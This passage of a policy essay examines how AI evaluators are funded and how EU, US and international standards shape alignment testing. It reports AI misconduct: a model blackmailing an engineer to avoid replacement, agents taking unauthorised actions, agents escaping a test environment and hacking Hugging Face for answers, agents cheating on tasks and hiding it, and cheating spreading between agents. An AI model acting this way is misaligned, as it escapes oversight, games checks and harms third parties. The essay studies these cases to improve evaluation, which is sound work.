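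METR also promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports on companies. Disclosure is needed because the rule on money doesn't cover free tokens. For example, someone reading a METR report on OpenAI should be able to find out whether OpenAI was also giving METR access for unrelated research.

Apollo Research generally asks whoever it works for to pay the market rate, because it argues that evaluators need fair pay if testing is to grow into an established industry. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that Apollo refuses payment that depends on the result and any job that would misrepresent its research. Staff with a financial interest in a company stay out of that company's evaluation. These rules prevent a developer from offering Apollo a bonus for a good result, but the developer can still hire a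 more lenient evaluator next time, which is the usual problem when companies choose and pay their own examiners.

Apollo also refuses "miscellaneous grants or investments" from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. It published this rule on 26 November 2025, the same month the Forum awarded Apollo its grant from the AI Safety Fund. Apollo has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the fund's contributors.

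The grant doesn't break the rule as Apollo words it, because the money came from a pooled fund and not directly from a company. Apollo published only some details of its internal policy, and the full version may cover pooled funds. Pooling weakens the link between any one company and the evaluator, since OpenAI can't take back its share of a grant. But the contributors share some interests. All four developers, for example, would benefit from a test that treated a certain kind of deception as harmless. Apollo could clarify this by adding a sentence on pooled funds to the public version of its policy.

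I would put more weight on METR's rule than on Apollo's, mainly because outsiders can check it more easily. If METR took a payment from OpenAI, it might appear in either organisation's accounts. Nobody outside Apollo can easily check whether the prospect of another contract affected the wording of a report. But METR's approach works only while donors are willing to pay, and Apollo's could support many more evaluators.

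### What the donors want tested

Philanthropists don't usually profit when a model passes a test, but they have opinions about which tests matter. METR exists to study whether developers might lose control of their AI systems, which it says could harm humanity. That gives people who share the concern a reason to support it, while those more worried about biased hiring software will fund other groups. Suspicions of donor influence also surrounded RAND in 2023, when reports on its planned partnership with NIST mentioned RAND's ties to technology billionaires.

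Donors exert this influence mainly through the choice of subject. They needn't ask for a particular result if they can fund an organisation that already studies what they care about. Their choices then affect official guidance, because an agency can cite a protocol for testing autonomous agents only if somebody has paid to write one. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* finds that people from poorer regions are consistently underrepresented among those who evaluate AI's effects on society, which suggests where the gaps are. An evaluator in Nairobi who wants to know how a model treats Swahili-speaking patients may find much less existing work to use than one who wants to know whether the model can hack a server.

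Evaluators also have some reason to publish alarming results, since these help them raise money from donors concerned about catastrophe. It is reassuring that METR has published less alarming results too. One of its best-known findings is that the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubled about every seven months over six years. In a controlled trial, it also found that experienced programmers overestimated how much AI tools helped them. METR advertises both findings to donors, although the second gives little reason to fear runaway AI.

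Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* calls philanthropic funding "unpredictable and insufficient" and proposes that leading AI companies pay into a common assessment fund. The Frontier Model Forum would convene the founding members and provide the first money. The fund would give evaluators a steadier income, and no company would pay its own evaluator directly.

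Like the proposed common assessment fund, the AI Safety Fund had pooled money and an independent administrator, but when the administrator closed, control passed to the companies' own association. The new fund would need a successor administrator in place from the start, one that the companies can't choose or dismiss by themselves.

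## When does a voluntary reference become hard to ignore?

A voluntary document becomes hard to ignore when somebody with power over a company relies on it. A regulator may accept it as evidence of compliance, a customer may write it into a contract, or a judge may ask why the company ignored it. The EU's presumption of conformity has the strongest effect, but so far it applies to one AI standard and no tests of general-purpose models.

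### The presumption of conformity

Since 1985, the EU has written many of its product laws to state only the essential requirements, leaving the technical detail to harmonised standards. In its request for AI standards, the European Commission states that high-risk systems that follow a cited standard are legally "presumed to be in conformity with the essential requirements" that the standard covers.

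Nobody has to follow the standard, but a company that does has an advantage in a dispute. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards, the presumption means that public authorities have to disprove conformity. Suppose two companies sell hiring software, and an inspector doubts that either product is accurate enough. The first company followed a cited standard on accuracy, so the inspector has to show that its product breaks the law anyway. The second used its own method and has to persuade the inspector that the method is sound. Most companies will prefer to follow the standard because that is easier to defend, even though their own method may be better.

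The protection covers only the legal requirements that the standard addresses. Each cited AI standard has an annex that matches its clauses to articles of the AI Act, so a company that follows a standard on record-keeping can't use it to answer a complaint about biased training data. If the European Parliament or a member state formally objects to a cited standard, the European Commission can keep, restrict or withdraw the citation, and withdrawal ends the protection.

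The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. By October 2026 it had cited one standard, and the rest were still in development, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated that month. The cited standard is EN 18286, on quality management, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says "changes everything". The standard took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, when theOught Official Journal published the Commission's decision, according to the tracking site Digital Policy Alert.

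EN 18286 covers how a company defines, runs and maintains a quality management system for its AI work. Judging by that scope, it is more likely to make a company write down its testing procedure than to specify which test to use. It is also unclear what the company gains from following the standard. The European Commission describes the presumption of conformity as covering Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, but the duty to have a quality management system is in Article 17. European Parliament Research describes the presumption more broadly, as covering "the corresponding requirements and obligations". The Commission presumably agrees with the broader reading, since otherwise it would have little reason to cite the standard.

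For now, a company loses nothing by ignoring EN 18286. The rules for most high-risk systems do not apply until 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws do not apply until 2 August 2028. Both dates are later than lawmakers first planned, partly because CEN and CENELEC missed a deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025. The recitals of the regulation that postponed the rules (on EUR-Lex, the EU's online law library) mention the "delayed preparation of standards". The standards changed the law's timetable before most of them existed because, without them, each company would have had to work out alone what the Act's general terms require.

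Those terms leave a lot open. For example, the Act requires companies to use data practices "appropriate" to a system's purpose and to look for bias. Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, argue that this leaves difficult normative questions to bodies whose expertise is mainly technical. CEN and CENELEC had already approved two documents related to bias, neither a full standard, and Davis and Schmidt think both avoid the question of what bias is. They see a risk that a standard could be too vague to help anyone or too rigid for the variety of systems it covers. A vague standard would worry a regulator more, since a company might earn the presumption by doing very little. The Commission can prevent this by refusing to cite the standard.

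The Act also allows harmonised standards for general-purpose models, but by October 2026 the Commission hadn't requested any. AI agents may fall outside the current standards too. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) says that most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but not necessarily as high-risk ones. It also argues that the Act's measures of performance, which are accuracy, consistency and robustness, suit agents badly. An agent that books travel could meet a standard for accurate answers and still buy the wrong ticket after forty steps.

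### What the EU's top court has decided

A contract dispute over stone aggregate settled the status of harmonised standards. A building in Dublin cracked after Irish Asphalt supplied aggregate for it, and the builder, James Elliott Construction, sued for breach of contract. The contract called for aggregate that met the Irish version of the harmonised standard EN 13242. Ireland's Supreme Court asked the European Court of Justice whether the European court could interpret the harmonised standard, since a private body had written it.

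In *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016), the European Court of Justice ruled that it could interpret EN 13242, a European standard for construction aggregate. Once the European Commission had cited the standard, aggregate that complied with it could circulate freely throughout the EU, and member states could not add their own requirements. Germany had already lost a case for trying to do that with other construction products. The Commission had also requested the standard, monitored the work on it and controlled the citation that gave it legal effect. The judges concluded from this that a harmonised standard of this kind "forms part of EU law". Companies could prove compliance in other ways, but the judges said this didn't cancel the standard's legal effects.

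The judges then ruled that the presumption only lets a product onto the market and doesn't decide whether the seller has kept its contract. An Irish court could therefore accept evidence from tests other than those in EN 13242, and it didn't have to presume that compliant aggregate was fit for its purpose. If the same reasoning applies to AI, an employer could buy hiring software that meets every cited standard and still sue the seller when the software rejects qualified applicants.

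In the gravel case, EN 13242 also has categories for the sulphur content of aggregate but refers to another document, EN 1744-1, for the method of measuring it. CEN had adopted EN 1744-1 without a request from the Commission. A harmonised AI standard could likewise set a general requirement for accuracy and cite a separate document for the test. The people who wrote the test would then help decide which products pass, even if the Commission had never asked them to write it. The Commission could still review the test before citing the main standard, and would need to, because a weak test would undermine a strict requirement.

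The ruling led the Commission to publish references to standards in the legislation section of the Official Journal instead of the notices section. It also led the Commission to write guidance for the officials who check standards before they are cited.

The second important case was about toys. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, and the Commission refused. On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice annulled the refusal. It found an overriding public interest in disclosure because the standards "form part of EU law owing to their legal effects", according to IPPT's *CJEU, 5 March 2024* (2024), a summary on an intellectual property site.

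The standards bodies read the judgment narrowly. In CEN-CENELEC's *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024), published the same day, they point out that the ruling leaves their copyright intact. Shops also still charge for the standards. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists EN 18286 for sale as a PDF. Someone who asks the Commission for a free copy now has a strong argument, but a small company that doesn't know about the toy case will probably pay.

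The judgment concerns finished standards. The European Ombudsman noted in her letter to the Commission that the Court took no position on minutes, agendas or lists of participants. A company can therefore insist on reading a rule but may still be unable to find out who proposed it.

### What signing the EU Code gives a company

There are no harmonised standards for general-purpose models, so developers can use the Code of Practice instead. Under the AI Act, they may rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. Developers that follow neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess.

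Signing the Code has less legal effect than following a harmonised standard. The European Commission calls codes and standards similar practical tools but says that the presumption of conformity, the legal presumption that a company has met its obligations, is "unique to harmonised standards". A signatory can still point to the Code when officials ask how it meets its obligations.

The main benefit of signing the Code is a simpler relationship with the regulator. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission said it would focus on whether signatories keep to the Code. It can also take their commitments into account when it sets a fine, which can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models in August 2026.

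The guidelines suggest that developers who don't sign the Code compare their own measures with it and explain the gaps. They also say that these developers may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. So even a company that rejects the Code will probably have to read it closely. Meta said in July 2025 that it wouldn't sign. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright obligations.

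The alternative has to be adequate, but it doesn't have to resemble the Code. Suppose the Code calls for a particular kind of outside review, but a company that hasn't signed it finds that a permanent internal team with full access to the model catches more problems. The company could present the team's records as evidence, and the AI Office might accept them. But the company would have to collect that evidence and wait for an answer, while a signatory could use a procedure that officials already know.

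The Code's position is also temporary, at least formally. If the Commission requested standards for general-purpose models, a committee would write them, and companies that followed the cited versions would get a presumption of conformity, which the Code can't give. A developer unhappy with the Code might therefore welcome a standard, especially if its own staff could help draft it.

### What American state laws do with standards

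The main duties in California's SB 53 apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with very large amounts of computing power. Since January 2026, these developers have had to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks that describes, among other things, their approach to "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

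The law names no standard, and it requires developers to describe how they use standards rather than to adopt any. A developer could meet this part of the law by writing that it had considered NIST AI 800-2 and preferred its own method, though it might have to defend that choice in public. The phrase "industry-consensus best practices" also favors the industry, because a report from the Frontier Model Forum is an obvious candidate and the Forum's members include companies that the law covers.

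SB 53 requires developers to comply with their own frameworks, and California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. If a company writes that it will follow AI 800-2 when it tests for biological risks, the state can hold it to the draft's advice. This is a sensible way to stop companies from advertising safety measures they don't use. But it also gives their lawyers a reason to make commitments vaguer, for example by replacing "ten runs of each question" with "an appropriate number of runs".

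Another part of the law lets California's emergency services office designate a federal guidance document whose requirements for reporting serious incidents are at least as strict as the state's. A developer can then choose to follow that document instead of the state rule. If it does, failing to meet the document's requirements breaks California law. This applies only to incident reports, so advice on evaluations wouldn't gain the same effect.

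New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, so developers can probably use much of the same paperwork in both states.

Texas gives one of NIST's publications a more direct legal effect. The state's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect in January 2026 and bans certain intentional uses of AI, such as building a system to encourage self-harm. A company has a defence if it both discovers a violation through internal review and "substantially complies" with NIST's profile for generative AI, a companion to the AI Risk Management Framework, or with another recognised framework. A company that finds the violation through red-teaming has a defence without following the profile.

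The Texas law refers to the "most recent version" of the profile, which works like an undated reference in a standard. NIST could therefore change what the defence requires without a vote in the Texas legislature. This keeps the defence up to date with the technology, but a company could lose its protection if it doesn't notice that NIST has revised the profile.

Colorado's legislature put a similar defence in its 2024 AI Act, for companies that followed NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001 and corrected their own violations. It postponed the act in 2025, before anyone could use the defence, so a company that had already paid for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would have had no legal benefit from it yet.

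### Contracts and negligence

Customers can make a voluntary document binding without a new law. The US Defense Department did this with NIST SP 800-171, a set of recommended requirements for protecting sensitive information. NIST can't enforce them, but the department writes them into its contracts and asks suppliers to score their own compliance.

MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, gave itself a cyber security score of 104 in 2021, close to the maximum of 110. The following year, an outside consultant told it the score should have been −142. According to the US Justice Department, the company took almost a year to correct the figure and did so only after receiving a subpoena. In March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle the government's claims about its cyber security.

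The case wasn't about AI, but a government could do the same with an evaluation guide. A health ministry buying a diagnostic model could require the supplier to follow the Network's advice on keeping test questions separate. The contract would need to be specific, though, because much of the Network's guide relies on evaluators' judgement, whereas SP 800-171 has 110 requirements that an assessor can check one by one.

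Negligence claims are less predictable. An injured person has to persuade a court that the company failed to take reasonable care, and either side can point to a voluntary document as evidence of what careful companies do. But a court doesn't have to accept common practice as good enough. The best-known American example is the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932. Two tugboats lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey, and neither tug had a working radio to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the appeals court still held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution.

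An AI developer therefore can't assume that an industry report will protect it. If a developer followed a Forum report that recommended no test for a known danger, someone injured as a result could argue that the whole industry had been careless. The developer would have a better defence if the report explained why the omitted test didn't work. Ignoring a guide isn't automatically negligent, since the developer may have used a better method or the step it skipped may have had nothing to do with the injury.

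### One recommendation, from advice to penalty

The Network advises evaluators to run several trials of each question. If a model succeeds at a dangerous biology task in one attempt out of ten, an evaluator who tries the task once has a 90 per cent chance of missing this. With ten independent attempts the chance falls to about 35 per cent, and it takes 29 attempts to bring it below 5 per cent. A developer has reason to prefer a single attempt, because it costs less and makes the model look safer.

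In the EU, the strongest route from this advice to a penalty requires three steps, none of which has happened. The Commission would have to request a standard on testing general-purpose models, a committee would have to include repeated trials in it, and the Commission would have to cite the result. A developer that ran each task once would then have to convince the AI Office without the presumption. The record on high-risk systems suggests these steps would take several years, since the Commission requested standards for those systems in May 2023 and cited the first in October 2026.

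A reference could become hard to ignore in fewer steps under the Code. Officials already have the power to question a developer's evaluations, and they could ask why it ran each task only once. But they have no text that specifies how many trials are enough, so they would have to argue from the Code's general requirements on evaluation, and the developer could reply that its single attempt used a better prompt.

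In California, a recommended testing practice becomes enforceable only if the developer commits to it in its own framework. For example, the attorney general can seek a penalty if a developer's framework says it runs every biological test ten times but it runs some of them only once. Running a test once would not break a commitment if the framework never specified a number.

A customer could also specify the missing number of trials. A pharmaceutical company that licenses a model could require ten trials per task in the contract and ask for the logs, provided someone on its staff knew to do so. If the developer had run only one trial per task, the company could refuse to pay or sue for breach of contract, whatever the Network, the Commission or California said.

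## Do the references settle which alignment evaluations are adequate?

The current references don't settle which alignment evaluations are adequate. They would if they defined adequate testing, developers and auditors treated tests that met the definition as enough, and other tests became less common as a result. But the references don't define adequate testing, and other tests haven't become less common, since developers, government institutes and start-ups keep publishing alignment tests that no guidance describes. It is harder to tell whether auditors use only the published methods.

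### What the American and international guides leave out

The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is mostly about capability tests. It leaves out propensity evaluations, safeguard tests and evaluations of AI agents, although the Network adds that many of its practices also work for agents. It also doesn't cover how to build a new test or interpret the results. If an evaluator finds that a model cheats in 6 per cent of runs, the guide will have helped her record the runs properly, but it won't help her decide whether that rate is acceptable.

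NIST AI 800-2 has much the same focus. NIST writes in the introduction to the draft, quoted in Princeton University's comment, that it "focuses on using these evaluations to measure model capabilities", although many of the practices also suit other properties, such as robustness. According to ExecutiveGov, a news site about the US government, NIST also cautions that benchmarks work better for structured, stable tasks with checkable answers than for subjective or changing ones. Whether a model did what its user wanted is often subjective, so NIST's caution is a reason not to treat the draft as a standard for alignment tests.

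AI 800-1 mentions loss of control only in a definition. The U.S. AI Safety Institute quotes the legal definition of a dual-use foundation model, which gives three examples of dangerous abilities: helping people make weapons, carrying out cyber attacks, and allowing "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception. But the Institute limits its advice to people deliberately misusing a model, and says in a footnote that it doesn't cover accidental harms.

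The advice covers a criminal who uses a model to deceive a bank's security team, but not a model that hides a failed test from its own developer, because nobody has misused the model. So although the ability to deceive overseers can bring a model within the definition, developers who follow the draft need to test for it only where a person might exploit it. The Institute also tells them to manage the remaining risks and refers them to NIST's more general frameworks.

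The White House's unpublished framework might fill some of these gaps, but *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes it as a framework for evaluating capabilities.

### What commenters asked NIST to add

The Princeton researchers wanted NIST to treat reliability as a separate goal alongside capability. They had tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs. Accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability improved only slightly.

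Two agents that each complete 70 tasks out of 100 can need different amounts of checking. One fails the same 30 tasks every time, so its owner can give those tasks to a person. The other fails a different 30 on each run, so its owner has to check everything. The researchers ran each task five times to tell such agents apart, and asked NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement. In the draft, the number of trials is mainly a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

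Reliability differs from alignment, since a model that cheats in every run is perfectly consistent. But the Princeton researchers' framework also covers safety, which they measure by how often an agent breaks set rules and how much harm results. They had a language model read the full record of each run and look for violations, such as unauthorised changes. On a customer service benchmark, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which the final accuracy score wouldn't have revealed.

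The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and 17 other civil rights and civil society groups made a different complaint in NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). For the letter, the alliance tried out the draft guidance by asking several language models to recommend houses to potential buyers. It looked for racial bias and for steering, which means directing people towards or away from areas because of their race. This was a propensity evaluation, meaning a test of what the models tend to do.

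NFHA concluded that the most important decisions come at the start, when the evaluator chooses what to measure. An evaluator could follow all of NIST's advice on prompts, statistics and code without ever comparing the houses a model offers to a Black buyer and a white buyer with the same budget. The groups asked NIST to recommend tests for two kinds of discrimination in areas such as housing, lending and employment: giving different answers to people who differ only in a protected characteristic, such as race, and producing worse outcomes for one group overall. They also wanted advice on what to do when an evaluation finds harm.

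Neither letter includes a request for tests of whether a model deceives its developers or resists control. The Box Commons, a little-known group, came closer in its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), which asked NIST to recognise "behavioral safety" as a separate evaluation subject. Others may have made the same request, but NIST doesn't plan to publish the comments.

### What the EU Code requires

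The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) goes much further than the American and international guides. It requires every signatory to the safety chapter to assess four risks: weapons, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The chairs list misalignment, deception and power-seeking among the possible causes of loss of control.

An appendix lists ten propensities that could be sources of risk. They include misalignment with human intent or values, discriminatory bias, "lawlessness", harmful resistance to having goals changed, and collusion with other AI systems. Developers must consider this list when they identify risks, but they don't have to test for every item.

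The requirements for the tests are in Appendix 3 and a few other provisions, available on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety and Security Chapter* page. In the table, "affordances" are what a model has access to, such as tools and computing power.

| Subject | What signatories commit to | What the Code leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| What to test | Capabilities, propensities, affordances "and/or" effects, with some open-ended testing | Which propensities to test, and in what situations |
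| Quality | Internal validity, external validity and reproducibility | How much evidence is enough for each |
| Drawing out behaviour | State-of-the-art methods that reduce the risk of a model underperforming or deceiving the tester | Which methods those are |
| Time | Enough to design, run and analyse each test; 20 business days suits most | When a test needs longer |
| Outside evaluators | Independent tests as well as internal ones, with two exceptions | Which qualified evaluator to choose |
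| Acceptable risk | Measurable risk levels defined by capabilities | Where each level starts, and whether propensities count |

Internal validity means results are accurate within the test. The chairs suggest showing it with large enough samples, repeated runs and close reading of the records, but they don't specify a sample size or number of runs. For external validity, developers can document how the test differs from real use. Reproducibility means other people can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

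The Code has no separate requirement for construct validity. A developer that counted only deleted checks, like the evaluator at the clinic, could meet all three requirements and still be wrong to call the result a measure of honesty. An official could object to such a test under the general requirement to use appropriate methods, but would have no specific clause to cite.

The "and/or" in the first row of the table also lets a developer argue that its model isn't skilled enough to escape control, so the company doesn't need to find out whether the model would try. That may be a good argument for a weak model, but it gets worse as models improve, and the Code doesn't specify when a developer has to stop using it.

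Propensities are also optional when signatories decide how dangerous a model is. For loss of control, they must define risk levels "in terms of model capabilities" and may add propensities. Two models that can both disable their own monitoring could therefore be assigned the same level, even if one did so in 1 of 1,000 tests and the other in 300. The developer must consider everything it learned from testing before deciding that the risk is acceptable, but its risk levels don't have to specify how much that difference counts.

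A model that is about as safe as an earlier one doesn't need outside evaluators. To qualify, it must score no higher than the earlier model on capability benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. It must also have no "known differences" in propensities that would materially raise the risk. A developer that hasn't tested the new model for cheating may not know of any difference. The chairs also assume that developers understand the propensities of their own models well enough, including those of the earlier model. That assumption is generous, because developers are often surprised by what their models do.

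The main standard in the chapter is the "state of the art", which the chairs define as going beyond best practice. They define best practice as the methods "accepted amongst providers" of the most advanced models as the best available. This lets the requirements improve without anyone rewriting the Code, but it also means developers help set their own standard. If none of the leading companies tested for collusion between models, the AI Office would have to look to outside research to argue that a signatory should.

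An evaluator also needs to know how the developer wants the model to behave. The Code requires companies to give the AI Office a specification of this, including the model's principles and how it should prioritise them. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* points out that the Code doesn't say how detailed the principles must be. GovAI argues that a specification should include all intended behaviour that significantly affects the risks, such as limits on what a model may do without permission. "Report any check you can't pass, and don't change it" would be much easier to test than "Be honest and helpful".

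Not everyone thought loss of control deserved this much attention. The Center for Democracy and Technology, which signed the civil rights groups' letter to NIST, complained that the first draft of the Code neglected current, documented risks to fundamental rights in favour of "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" (CDT 2024). The final Code lists discrimination among the propensities and the examples of possible risks, but not among the four risks that every signatory must assess. If the AI Office publishes more detailed advice on propensities, it will have to decide how much testing each of these concerns deserves.

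CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, described the safety chapter as a minimum standard that may shape expectations in other countries. For alignment evaluation, the chapter requires serious work on loss of control but doesn't specify a sufficient test. The contractors working on loss of control for the Commission may supply one, although outsiders may never see it.

### How the gaps could steer testing

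Guidance can make a test less common without forbidding it. Ready-made packages are already convenient, and the Code gives developers another reason to use them, because publicly available tools and technical standards can help show reproducibility. A company that writes a new test for deception can still build it in Inspect, but it has to document everything itself and won't have other people's results to compare with its own.

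Automatic scoring also narrows the choice of tests, as the Network warns. In NFHA's housing test, automatic scoring missed invented answers and faulty prompts that people noticed when they read the raw data.

If a person needs 15 minutes to read a record and decide whether the model misled its user, 200 records take 50 hours, more than a working week. A capability benchmark with fixed answers can score 200 responses in seconds. The Network expects new evaluators to start with automated tests, and NIST says that these may be particularly useful when time, expertise or money is short. Both are right, but small evaluators are usually short of money and may never get to the slower tests.

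Clients can make this worse. Suppose a hospital hires an evaluator and asks for "testing in line with NIST AI 800-2". The evaluator can spend the whole budget on benchmarks and deliver what the hospital ordered. If she proposes another week to test whether the model hides its mistakes, the purchasing department may reasonably ask which guideline requires it. According to The Box Commons, evaluation results increasingly inform insurance, certification and regulatory compliance. An insurer that asks only whether a developer followed the guideline would have the same problem.

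This story is plausible, but there is little evidence for it so far. It would be more convincing if evaluators' contracts showed that clients stopped paying for propensity tests after NIST published the draft. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), an outside review of AI companies, provides a small piece of evidence. It compares eight developers with the Code's requirement on drawing out a model's behaviour. That requirement applies to propensities as well as capabilities, but the comparison is about tests of dangerous capabilities. The institute may have considered propensities elsewhere, but a company that wanted a good result on this indicator would put its effort into cyber and weapons tests.

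### Other explanations for the gaps

The simplest explanation is that alignment evaluation isn't ready for detailed guidance. Evaluators can't reliably tell whether a model has recognised a test, and they disagree about what a model should do. NIST says that consistent practices are "only beginning to emerge" for AI evaluation in general. Publishing firm advice on alignment evaluation, the hardest kind, would be odd while the advice on the easiest kind is unfinished.

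Immature methods can't be the whole explanation, though, because governments already run such tests. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026), published in the same month as the Network's guide, reported that UK AISI had tested five leading models for cheating on cyber security tasks. All five cheated, and most didn't admit it when asked. The institute could presumably write at least provisional advice on how to run such tests.

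Another explanation is that more documents are coming. The Network says it may cover propensity and safeguard evaluations in future publications, and CAISI expects to write guidelines on other types of evaluation. It is sensible to start with the tests that most evaluators run first.

NIST has published several related texts since the draft of AI 800-2, but none is a guide to propensity evaluation. NIST's *New Report* introduces AI 800-3, which applies statistical models to benchmark results. The November draft covers uplift studies. An evaluator could adapt the TEVV-Athlon method from NIST (2026) to study deception, but would have to design the test herself.

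NIST's testing programmes are a little broader than its guides. GovCIO's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* describes a programme that studies how AI systems behave when people use them, through model tests, red-teaming and field trials. NIST could turn the findings into advice on propensities. If it publishes another three guides on capabilities first, the planned sequence will become a weaker explanation for the lack of such advice.

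In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Lutnick told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" and gave cyber security, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. All three depend heavily on what a model can help someone do. An official who wanted to write a guide on power-seeking would first have to explain how it fitted these instructions. The Network's other members have different mandates, but its guide builds on CAISI's draft and had to suit every member.

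These explanations are compatible, and none requires that anyone wanted alignment tests left out, but they lead to different predictions. If the methods are the problem, guidance should follow once researchers agree on how to deal with models that recognise tests, but if the mandate is the problem, better research won't be enough to produce it.

### Alignment tests that no guidance asked for

Developers were publishing alignment evaluations before either the Network's guide or AI 800-2 existed. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, includes a long alignment assessment. In one test, the model learned that it was about to be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In one version of the test, it tried to blackmail the engineer in 84 per cent of runs.

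In August 2025, OpenAI instead looked for signs of deception in GPT-5's written reasoning during conversations typical of ChatGPT. It found them in about 2 per cent of responses, compared with almost 5 per cent for an earlier model, o3. Google tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro understood its own situation and could act without being noticed, two abilities a model would need to undermine human oversight. These were therefore capability evaluations, although their purpose was to assess alignment risks.

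No guidance specified any of these particular tests. The EU Code may have encouraged the companies to run tests like these, since the chairs were already circulating drafts when Anthropic published its card. But the three companies examined different things: what a model does in an extreme situation, what it does in ordinary conversations, and what it would be able to hide. If a shared reference had established which evaluations are adequate, their reports would look more alike.

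More recent system cards also describe misbehaviour outside tests. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public documents, and METR believes that most of them happened during real use. Anthropic's system cards supplied 21 of them, including 13 from the card for Claude Mythos Preview and seven from the one for Opus 4.7. The other three came from an OpenAI blog post, and none came from Google. These counts are weak evidence of whose models behave worst. METR included only incidents that companies had described in enough detail, so a company that publishes less will look better.

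In August 2026, British government testers running a safety evaluation found that agents using models from Anthropic and OpenAI had taken unauthorised actions online, according to Stokel-Walker in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*.

A capability test sometimes reveals a propensity that nobody set out to measure. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. They were looking for the answers to a cyber security evaluation, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Following the Network's advice to isolate the test environment would have helped to protect the score and possibly Hugging Face. But an evaluator who only wants a clean score might fix the leak, rerun the test and discard the most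 important finding, which is that the agents would hack another company to get the answers.

### What a capability score misses

In December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan launched a public record of its safety tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which lists cheating on ordinary tasks in its loss of control category. Each model's score is its average rate of cheating over 25 scenarios. Of the 20 models listed, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8 per cent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8 per cent, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

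Suppose two models each pass an automatic check on 80 of 100 tasks, so they have the same capability score. One cheated on one task and the other on 63. The first completed at least 79 tasks honestly, but the second may have completed as few as 17 honestly. An evaluator who follows the Network's advice to search the records for shortcuts would notice this difference, which the score alone doesn't show.

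Knowing which company made a model isn't a good substitute for testing it either. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent, both far less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash. A customer who switched from one of these models to another would need to test again.

Stronger models may cheat less because they can finish more tasks honestly. If so, a capability score would predict some of the cheating. To test this, someone would have to compare the capability and cheating scores for all 20 models, and preferably check whether each model also cheats on tasks it can do without cheating.

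Gray Swan's average also doesn't show how cheating is spread across scenarios. A model that cheats in every run of two scenarios and never in the other 23 scores 8 per cent, the same as a model that cheats in 8 per cent of runs in every scenario. A company could avoid the two situations in which the first model cheats, but it would have to monitor the second model everywhere.

The results also depend on what Gray Swan counts as cheating. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. Gray Swan counts this as cheating because the agent reached its goal by crossing a boundary. Another evaluator might call it carelessness and leave it out, which could change the ranking. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private, which makes it harder for outsiders to check such decisions.

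The results also don't show how much cheating is too much. If a guide banned all cheating, GPT-6.2 Astra and all five models that UK AISI tested would fail. With a limit of 5 per cent, Astra would pass and Gemini 4 Neon would fail. The right limit depends on the job. A company might tolerate one cheat in 100 when a model sorts holiday photographs, but not when it checks drug doses.

Even a low score may not hold once agents work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents, using six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the record showed that the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent cheated too. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected".

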